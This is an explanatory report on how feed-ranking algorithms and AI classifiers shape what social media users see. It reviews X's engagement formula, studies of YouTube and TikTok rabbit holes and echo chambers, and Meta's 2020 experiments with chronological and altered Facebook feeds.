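# Using AI to curate social media feeds against misinformation, hate and harassment

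## How could AI protect people in a social media feed?

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) shows a user who opens the app. Software chooses and orders the posts, a process called feed ranking. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time each post will get from that user. They do this for commercial reasons. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes session length, engagement and return visits as measures of the attention that companies sell to advertisers.

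Critics blame this method for spreading falsehoods, rewarding abuse and setting political camps against each other. Large language models (LLMs) have prompted proposals to address these problems within the feed. LLMs are AI models trained on text, and they can classify, write and answer in ordinary language. Some proposals would move hostile posts lower in the feed. Others would have an AI write corrections or talk to the people who post abuse.

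### How a feed is built

X makes a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. When a user opens the main feed, as X (2026) describes it in the documentation, the system gathers candidate posts from two places: accounts the user follows, and strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted. A model adapted from Grok, the company's LLM, then estimates how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

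Score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A last set of filters removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by JOPR, walks through the code that X released in August 2026. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, selects fifty and shows thirty-five. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply had a weight of 5, and a report had a negative weight 468 times the size of a like's. The formula multiplies the report weight by the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post, which is usually tiny. It doesn't count reports or likes that other people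 have already made, so the claim that went around that one report cancels 468 likes is false.

In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called X's design a standard one that most major platforms use, and added that platforms change their weights often. On X, a reply counted for 54 times as much as a like in 2023, according to figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026, a reply counted for ten times as much as a like.

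### A worked example

Take an invented platform that predicts only two actions and scores each post like this:

Score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply)

In this invented example, a news explainer and an insult to the other political party are both candidates for the top place in one user's feed. All the numbers are also invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Engagement score | Toxicity | Score minus half of toxicity |
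|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Insult to the other party | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

The user is more likely to like the explainer, but the insult ranks much higher because people argue with insults and a reply counts as much as ten likes. This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it, since the formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight.

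Now the platform adds an AI classifier that estimates each post's toxicity, meaning the share of human raters who would call the text rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The platform subtracts half of that estimate from each post's score, which reverses the order of the two posts. Both stay on the platform, and anyone can still find them. Ranking that gives weight to a social goal, alongside engagement or instead of it, is called prosocial ranking. Besides reducing toxicity, it can use bridging, which favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of.

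The size of the penalty matters as much as the classifier. In this example, the order flips only if the platform subtracts more than a third of the toxicity estimate. If it subtracts a fifth, the insult still ranks first, with a score of 0.30 against about 0.20 for the other post. Facts about the two posts can't determine how large the penalty should be, so somebody has to choose it.

X seems to have started making a narrower correction, aimed at spam and bait rather than hostility. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of X's code from December 2026, Mick reports that Grok labels posts that appear to fish for replies. Mick also reports that, according to X, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their rank, but could not confirm that this rule is switched on. If it is, a major platform already uses an LLM's judgement of a post's purpose to override an engagement prediction.

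Changing a post's score does not necessarily change its audience by the same proportion. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that their reach might have grown by less or more than that, because each reader's reaction affects what the system shows next. The arithmetic above shows which post comes first, but it takes an experiment to find out how many people then see the insult and whether those who miss it are any better off.

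### Where AI can act

Changing the score is one of eight places where an AI system can step in:

- **Remove:** the platform deletes the post for everyone.
- **Hide:** the post stays up, but a user's feed leaves it out or covers it with a warning that the user can tap through.
- **Downrank:** the post moves lower in the feed.
- **Uprank:** the post moves higher.
- **Insert:** the feed shows a post that ordinary ranking would not have picked, such as a news report or a view from the other side.
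- **Attach a correction:** a label or note appears with the post. X's Community Notes, which volunteers write and rate, are the best-known case.
- **Prompt the author:** the app asks the writer to reconsider before the post goes out.
- **Reply:** an AI account answers the post, in public or in private.

Mistakes harm different people in different ways. Wrongly removing a post silences its author, who usually finds out. Wrongly downranking a post does less damage, but people may never notice it. Narayanan described the growing practice of quietly demoting posts that come close to breaking the rules as a major transparency problem. A wrong correction puts a false statement next to a true one, under the platform's name.

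Platforms can also apply the same tool more strictly for some users than for others. JOPR found two sets of visibility rules in X's code, with 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author. Some of the spam classifiers in the stricter set aim to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch more posts that aren't spam. X accepts those mistakes when it recommends a stranger's post but avoids them when the user follows the author. It can therefore hide a post from one user and show it to another who follows the author.

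### Different problems, different remedies

In public debate, people tend to lump several complaints about social media together. These complaints overlap, but a tool that works on one can be useless against another.

Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them means to deceive. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, use the word more narrowly. They follow the researcher Claire Wardle in using "misinformation" for honest mistakes, "disinformation" for deliberate falsehoods, and "malinformation" for true content spread to do harm. The distinction matters for punishing authors, but much less for protecting a reader who is about to believe a false claim. The obvious remedies are corrections, lower ranking and better information nearby. A toxicity penalty does almost nothing against misinformation, because a calm, courteous post with a made-up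 statistic about vaccines could score 0.02, just like the news explainer.

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. It often contains no factual claim to correct. Many European states prohibit speech that the US Constitution protects. Software can find crude hate speech fairly easily, but Rieger and Haim warn that implicit hate, negative stereotypes and messages that combine text and images remain much harder to detect. They also warn that people keep adapting to evade detection.

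Harassment is abuse aimed at a particular person, often repeated or sent by many people at once. The messages together may be worse than any one of them, as when someone receives four hundred that read "we know where you work." A classifier that reads each post separately will miss this pattern. Downranking the abuse for bystanders also fails to protect the target if the platform still delivers every message to that person.

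An echo chamber is a setting in which a user meets mostly views like their own. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows towards one kind of content; radicalisation is the further claim that the content also grows more extreme. These are patterns across many posts, so every item in an echo chamber can be true and polite. This makes them difficult to address with X's model, which scores each candidate post without reference to the others, partly so that the system can store and reuse the scores. Variety has to come from a later step, such as the one JOPR describes, which weighs a post's score against its similarity to other posts near the top of the list. Rabbit holes are harder to address because they develop over days or weeks, and a single screen may look ordinary.

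Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The problem lies in users' feelings, and the feed is at most one cause among many. Breaking up an echo chamber means showing people posts from the other side, which may increase their dislike of that side if the posts are hostile.

### From pattern matching to reading

Platforms have used automation against bad posts for over a decade. According to Wihbey's *Governing Babel* (2025), a history and critique of how platforms govern speech, review teams of five to ten people were common in the early years, even at the larger companies. The companies then expanded their teams, hired outside contractors and, after roughly 2012, came to rely on machine learning to flag posts, which let them filter and downrank posts in large numbers. Facebook added outside fact-checkers in 2016,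 but its parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end that programme.

Those older classifiers learned which words and images tended to occur in posts that moderators had removed, so they had trouble with sarcasm, quotation and in-jokes. LLMs raised the hope of software that could come closer to reading posts. Dave Willner, who led teams at Meta and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, told Wihbey that an LLM "functionally is equivalent to a human reading a document" and responding to it. If he is right, a platform could apply rules that depend on context to every post, and spare human moderators some of the work of looking at violence and sexual abuse.

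Wihbey argues, with qualifications, that AI can be "a defender of the information environment". Behind the scenes, better tools could flag, classify and downrank posts, and ranking could favour reliable information over raw engagement. His more novel proposal is a chatbot "referee" that would warn users, try to calm arguments and ask people what they meant. His case for it is largely political. He argues that removal would be too harsh for most troublesome posts, and that the right wants platforms to leave speech alone while the left wants them to act. A chatbot would let platforms respond without deleting posts.

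Wihbey also has serious reservations. LLMs can produce output that no one predicted, make mistakes on hard tasks such as fact-checking, and pick up biases from their training data. Tools for spotting AI fakes work badly outside the West because platforms have trained them on too little non-Western material. Some of these concerns are out of date, since the models Wihbey could assess in 2023 and 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026.

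Wihbey's other objections do not depend on how good the models are. When people argue in public, they reveal what they think and which norms they will defend, and onlookers learn from seeing one person correct another. An AI that settled every quarrel would take that away. Wihbey also warns of "epistemic risk", a loop in which AI-made falsehoods fill the internet and new models train on them and spread the distortion further. An AI moderator that learns from the content it moderates can therefore get worse as that content does.

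Users also seem to want limits. In 2023 Wihbey's team at Northeastern University surveyed about a thousand people in the United States, Britain and Canada. About half would accept a company chatbot that started a public conversation with someone who appeared to have broken the rules. But more than 80% worried that such bots would misread context, spoil contact with other humans or make flawed decisions. Respondents were fairly comfortable with AI that adds warning labels, but much less comfortable with AI that suspends accounts without human review.

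The book could offer little evidence that any of this works in a feed. An LLM could understand posts well enough to be an excellent classifier without making a platform's users better informed, less abused or less hostile.

### How to read the evidence

Experiments on feeds tend to report small numbers in unfamiliar units, such as points on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. A common measure of affective polarization is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 points. The gap can shrink because people warm to the other party or because they cool towards their own, so it is worth checking which rating changed.

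The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's scores typically vary, and it lets researchers compare results from different scales. Suppose people's ratings of the other party on a feeling thermometer average 30 with an SD of 20, and a new feed raises the average to 32. The effect is two points, or 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a person from the middle of the original distribution to about the 54th percentile. Nobody would notice so small a change in a friend. It might matter across tens of millions of users if it lasts, but an experiment of a few weeks can't show whether it will. Percentages can also mislead, because a 20% rise in clicks may mean twelve clicks in a hundred instead of ten.

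Comparing people who see a lot of abuse online with people who see little doesn't isolate the effect of the feed, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Those who see more abuse may follow more politics or have been angrier to begin with. Assigning feeds at random makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, including those no one thought to measure, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feed.

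D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, used this method to test the engagement formula. They showed 1,534 Americans lists of ten news items on the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and randomly chose one of two rules to order each list. The first rule counted every click equally and gave everyone a shared list. The second gave left, centre and right users separate lists, and counted a click followed by a like or share 101 times as much as a plain click. The second rule raised clicks on extreme news from the user's own side by about 20%, mostly by drawing clicks away from centrist news.

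A preliminary experiment with 432 people suggests why. After clicking on an item, about half of the users with extreme views would like or share it, compared with 30% to 40% of other users, so a rule that rewards likes and shares gives those with extreme views extra influence over the ranking. Each step up the list also made a click about 9% more likely, so an item in first place was slightly more than twice as likely to be clicked as one in tenth.

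The study changed two things at once, and only its simulations can separate their effects. These suggest that the separate lists had the stronger influence. The study measured clicks on a website built for the purpose, not opinions. Every click also altered the list that the next person saw, so the clicks were not independent, which is a statistical problem peculiar to feeds. There were only three lists for each combination of topic and rule, too few for a statistical test that counts each list as one observation. D'Ignazi and colleagues instead grouped the clicks into blocks of ten to fifty and found the same pattern.

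Experiments on real platforms have a similar problem, because they usually change what some readers see without changing anything for the people who post. If a platform ranked insults lower in every feed, people might write fewer of them, or learn to write insults that a classifier mislabels as compliments, and a trial with a few thousand readers would detect neither change.

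## Do recommendation algorithms lead people into rabbit holes and echo chambers?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls her article one of the clearest statements of a view that many researchers then took for granted.

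That view treats echo chambers, rabbit holes and radicalisation as one thing, but they need separate tests. Researchers have found considerable evidence that users mostly see content from their own side and that recommendations become narrower, though users' own choices explain part of this. They have found much less evidence that the content becomes more extreme.

### What YouTube changed in 2019

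Most of this evidence dates from after YouTube changed its recommendation system. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false stories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site. The videos stayed up and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to subscribers of the channels that posted them.

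YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, explained that the new system combined human judgement with machine learning. Outside evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video, and doctors advised on medical claims. Models trained on those ratings then checked hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The company reported that after more than thirty changes, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to.

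*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) is a rare outside check that covers the periods before and after the change. The researchers collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from over a thousand news and information channels, and used a text classifier to identify conspiracy videos. The share of recommendations that led to such videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018, fell briefly to 3% in June 2019, and then slowly rose again. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share in early 2020 was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

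Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations, not viewing time, and collected them without logging in, so their results don't refute the company's figure of 70%. They also found that the improvement was uneven, because YouTube rarely recommended videos on the three subjects named in its announcement but still recommended videos on others, including the QAnon conspiracy theory. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) later repeated an earlier audit and found that results for some topics had got worse. For accounts that had watched anti-vaccination videos, the share of top recommendations that debunked the claims fell from 77% to 19%, while the share that promoted them rose from 1% to 11%. Changes in what people were uploading accounted for part of this.

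Outsiders can audit only the version of a recommendation system that is running at the time. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known early audits, covered 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment on far-right ones later. It could not separate the effect of recommendations from people's own tastes. The larger audits and experiments that tried to do so came later, so they describe the system after YouTube had changed it. Tufekci may have been right about YouTube in 2018, but nobody outside the company can rerun that version to check.

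### Do users mostly see their own side?

The largest test used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users so that researchers can record what a platform recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations through 20 videos.

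To place a video on the political scale, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those users followed:

Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 30 left-wing and 90 right-wing figures, for example, the video would score +0.5. Scores from +0.6 to +1 counted as very right, and scores below −0.6 as very left.

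The first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Including milder videos from the same side raises the figures to 77% and 81.7%. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the figures were 57.2% and 68.7%. The homepage therefore favoured the user's side but still showed videos from the other. About one in six of the top recommendations to very-left puppets came from the right.

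These puppets had watched videos from only one side, which few people do. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) studied real people logged in to their own accounts. In autumn 2020, the researchers recruited 1,639 Americans, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations. Each person started from one of 24 videos, chosen at random. Some then clicked on whatever interested them most, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

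Republicans saw somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people did when they could choose what to watch, but not when they followed fixed rules. Brown and colleagues conclude that the echo chambers were mild and that users' behaviour was their main cause. Their result is compatible with the puppet study because they started people on a video instead of the homepage, where Haroon and colleagues found personalisation to be strongest, and because real viewing histories are more mixed than the puppets'.

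TikTok users have less control over what they watch than YouTube users, who usually pick the next video from a list. TikTok picks the next video for them, and they can influence later choices only by skipping, liking and so on. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested the main feed with 323 week-long sock-puppet runs in New York, Texas and Georgia. Partisan puppets spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one party's side, then six days watching whatever the feed served. Republican puppets received about 11.8% more content from their own side than Democratic puppets did, and Democratic puppets received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The gap came more from videos attacking the other party than from videos praising a party. The researchers could classify only videos with English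 transcripts, about a quarter of those recommended, though a check suggested that the rest were similar.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance on X just after the 2024 election. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts, each with an LLM that played one of 14 characters and decided how to respond to each post. Compared with a chronological feed of followed accounts, X's main feed showed more right-leaning content to both left-wing and right-wing characters, and less left-leaning content to the right-wing ones.

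An echo chamber can be stronger on one political side than the other, but which side varies across studies. Haroon and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both found that YouTube leaned right. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites an earlier study by the same team, which found that YouTube's American recommendations leaned left.

### Do recommendations narrow towards one subject?

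The evidence for this claim is stronger. Brown and colleagues found that the political slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, whether people chose videos freely or followed a rule. The influence of earlier videos faded quickly, and the last two mattered most. YouTube acknowledged a version of the problem in 2019, describing users who watched one snickerdoodle recipe and then saw one cookie video after another. It responded by drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics.

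Recommendations still narrow towards a user's interests, but only partly. For *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism, set up three accounts posing as young American men, interested respectively in cryptocurrency, Minecraft and stand-up comedy. Over two weeks, between about half and two thirds of their homepage recommendations, including short videos, matched the original interest. The rest covered sport, religion, music and politics from both sides. ISD found no significant drift towards extremist or otherwise harmful material. Its 2022 and 2024 studies had found plenty of such material, but those accounts had subscribed to channels, and the 2022 accounts had trained on right-wing ones. The new study used only three accounts, and because they did not click on anything while ISD was recording, ISD could not test what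 happens when a user clicks on harmful recommendations.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) did let their accounts respond to videos. In September 2025 and January 2026, they ran 68 accounts in which an LLM read each video's description and transcript and decided whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos that took one side of a single contested topic. After that, they also responded to any cooking videos that appeared, as a neutral comparison.

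The results varied widely by topic. Over 15 days, the eight accounts that started with American politics received 5,117 political videos. Cooking levelled off at about a quarter of their feeds and never overtook politics. The eight accounts that started with the flat-earth theory received 735 videos about it, those that started with vaccines received 126, and those that started with climate change received six. In all three groups, cooking eventually overtook the starting topic.

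TikTok may be suppressing topics that attract misinformation, or it may simply have more cooking videos. Pecher and colleagues point out that vaccine hashtags were about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Still, the accounts engaged with every cooking video they were shown, while accounts that were rarely shown a climate video had little chance to signal interest in more. A feed that drops vaccine videos also drops accurate ones, and some of these accounts had started with videos defending vaccines.

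Among political videos, accounts that had started on one side mostly kept seeing that side, and the balance did not shift over time. Four more accounts that watched both sides equally received mostly left-leaning videos. That is the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024, but it is based on four accounts over ten days in one January. The audit recorded which side each video took, not how extreme it was, so it can't show whether TikTok radicalises anyone.

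### Do recommendations grow more extreme?

Haroon and colleagues did measure extremity. As their puppets followed the "up next" recommendations, the average slant of the very-left videos shown to the very-left puppets moved from −0.75 to −0.79. The equivalent figure for the very-right puppets moved from +0.77 to +0.79. These shifts are tiny on a scale two points wide, and they found none for the more moderate puppets.

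The pattern was more worrying for channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Because each puppet saw dozens of recommendations, 36.1% of all puppets, and 40% of the very-right ones, were recommended at least one listed channel. However, the list included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as white nationalist ones, so not all listed channels were extremist.

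Puppets that always accept the next recommendation can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. Someone who goes looking for far-right videos might find more of them without any help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed a method to separate the two influences:

1. The researchers took the viewing history of a real person from a panel that tracks Americans' desktop browsing, and selected 120 consecutive YouTube videos.
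2. Four bots, each with its own account, watched the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule: always the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.
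4. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and subtracted the average for each rule-following bot from the average for the control. A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

They repeated this for 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content, who are rare. The gap was positive under all three rules, so relying on the recommendations led to more moderate viewing. For the bot that always took the top sidebar video, the basic gap was 0.029 points of partisanship, and it grew by about 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60. Other things being equal, the gap for someone with 40 such videos would be about 0.15, five times the basic gap. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, and a separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

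The comparison has a weakness. The real people had also been seeing recommendations while they built up those histories, so YouTube may have partly shaped the preferences that the method treats as their own. The experiment does show that, from a given point onwards, heavy partisans would have seen milder videos if they had let the algorithm choose than the ones they picked themselves.

In a second experiment, the bots copied a far-right viewer and then switched to copying a centrist. Within roughly 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked the same as those for someone who had always watched centrist videos. This took no longer after 120 far-right videos than after 30. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

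### Do slanted recommendations change people's minds?

Studies that use bots can't measure whether recommendations change people's opinions, so Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, on gun control and the minimum wage, each person saw a starting video and then chose each following video from four options, up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four options took the same side as the previous video and one took the opposite side. For the rest, two options took each side.

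Slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering that share by 12 points among conservatives. But nearly all the effects on policy opinions, trust in the media and affective polarization were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so they would probably have detected anything much larger.

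A fourth experiment tested radicalisation directly by assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant ones. Moderates' opinions did shift modestly depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion.

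### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a far-right viewer's own choices average +0.8 on Haroon's scale and YouTube's recommendations average +0.5. A researcher who looks only at the recommendations would correctly report that YouTube recommends more right-wing content to the far right, while one who compares them with the viewer's own choices would also be correct in reporting that YouTube has a moderating influence.

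Averages also hide a small group of heavy viewers. Reason (2022) quotes a study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, which used survey and browsing data from 1,181 people. A small group with high prior levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They typically subscribed to the channels and often arrived through links on other sites, while YouTube rarely recommended such videos to non-subscribers. An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's team, summarised in the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, likewise found that people's radical viewing on YouTube closely matched their tastes elsewhere on the web.

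Brown's team also looked for rare cases. In an early version of the study, which Brookings published in 2022 as *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, 14 of 527 people (about 3%) ended up with recommendations that were both unusually extreme and unusually uniform. On a site of YouTube's size, 3% would be a great many people. But this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers told these people which recommendation to click for 20 steps in a row.

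The effects of long-term exposure are harder to measure. The people in Liu's experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, and Hosseinmardi's bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Liu and colleagues reply that many experiments detect persuasion after far less exposure, with a median of 101 seconds in the comparable studies they reviewed. Their small effects are therefore informative about a single session, but we can infer little from them about a teenager who watches for two hours a day over three years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that radical viewing does not rise on average in studies that follow real users for many months, but those studies track what people watch, not what they come to believe. Experiments that switch off engagement ranking for weeks come closer to an answer, although they test a different change.

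### What this means for remedies

A penalty on extreme videos would do little for most YouTube users, since their recommendations are not becoming much more extreme. The heaviest viewers of extremist content are also the hardest to reach with such a penalty. YouTube's 2019 change still allowed borderline videos to be recommended to a channel's subscribers, and Chen and colleagues found that most viewers of extremist channels subscribe to them. Extending the penalty to subscribers would reach that group, but it would also override their explicit choice to subscribe.

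Narrowing is a more promising target, because the audits detect it clearly and a platform can correct it without deciding which opinions are extreme. The sidebar depends heavily on the last few videos watched, so watching a different kind of video could change what it recommends next. The homepage changes more slowly, so someone trying to stop watching far-right videos would probably benefit from a simple way to clear their history. Changes to the ranking should matter more on TikTok, where the app picks each video, than on YouTube, but the results for vaccines and politics suggest that one setting will not suit every topic.

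Supporters of these remedies should promise changes in viewing before changes in opinion, because Liu's balanced recommendations changed what people watched far more than what they thought. An experiment that nudged YouTube users towards balanced news had a similar result.

Reducing recommendations can also affect what people share on other platforms. After YouTube's 2019 change, people shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending on both Twitter and Reddit, according to *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020). But on Reddit they shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall, perhaps because the change didn't affect milder videos from the same channels.

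## What happens when the engagement algorithm is switched off?

The simplest alternative to AI curation is to stop ranking posts. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows, without predicting what anyone will click on. If engagement ranking makes people more hostile or worse informed, a few months without it ought to help.

Researchers have tested switching off engagement ranking on Facebook, Instagram and X. This changed what people saw, sometimes for the worse, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. But switching it on changed some political opinions on X.

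### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram on consenting users. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and could not censor the findings. Three of the experiments each changed one feature of the feed for three months.

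In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some participants a chronological feed and left the others with the usual algorithm. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and a group on Instagram. Participants with the usual algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth. Iyer (2023) points out in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, which also have recommendation algorithms.

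The chronological feed on Facebook contained 43% fewer uncivil posts but 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Both were rare to begin with, at 3.2% and 2.6% of the average feed, so the change was about 1.4 fewer uncivil posts and 1.8 more posts from untrustworthy sources per hundred. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22.1% and uncivil content did not fall.

Guess and two of the same colleagues also led an experiment that removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also cut political news by more than half, because most political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares. Much of that news was reliable, and participants ended up knowing less about current events. They also saw more uncivil content, according to a news report in *Science* quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t)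 shape our political views*.

The third change targeted echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common echo chambers were among all active adult US Facebook users. The median user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from their own side.

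The researchers then downranked all posts from like-minded sources for some of the 23,377 participants, as strongly as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The share of content from these sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear political leaning, and participants saw only slightly more from the other side. They also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

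| Change to the Facebook feed | Content from untrustworthy sources | Uncivil content | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Up 68.8% | Down 43% | No detectable change |
| No reshared posts | Down 30.6% | Up | No detectable change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Down | Down | No detectable change |

The attitudes in the last column include affective polarization. In the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues used eight measures, which covered this, how extreme people's views were, and whether they believed false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure.

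Later papers from the same project reported similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effects. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. They found no measurable effect on people's attitudes or beliefs, even among those who had previously seen a lot of it. This suggests that downranking misinformation may not quickly change what people believe, but it shows that a platform can remove most of it from their feeds.

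### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the experiments in late 2020, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an altered version of the usual algorithm, and they had not reported the changes.

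Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. They argued that much of the apparent advantage of Facebook's algorithm over the chronological feed might therefore have come from the emergency measures. The estimate is uncertain because Meta has not published the timing or effects of most of these measures. A surge in false election stories may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

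The drop began on 3 November, so it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused all of it, and people viewed about the same number of posts each day, a rough calculation suggests that without the measures the chronological feed would have contained about 46% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, instead of 69% more.

*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism along with an editorial. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial accepted that Meta's measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which partly answers the criticism. They assigned the feeds at random, so their comparison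 remains valid for the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn. But it can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

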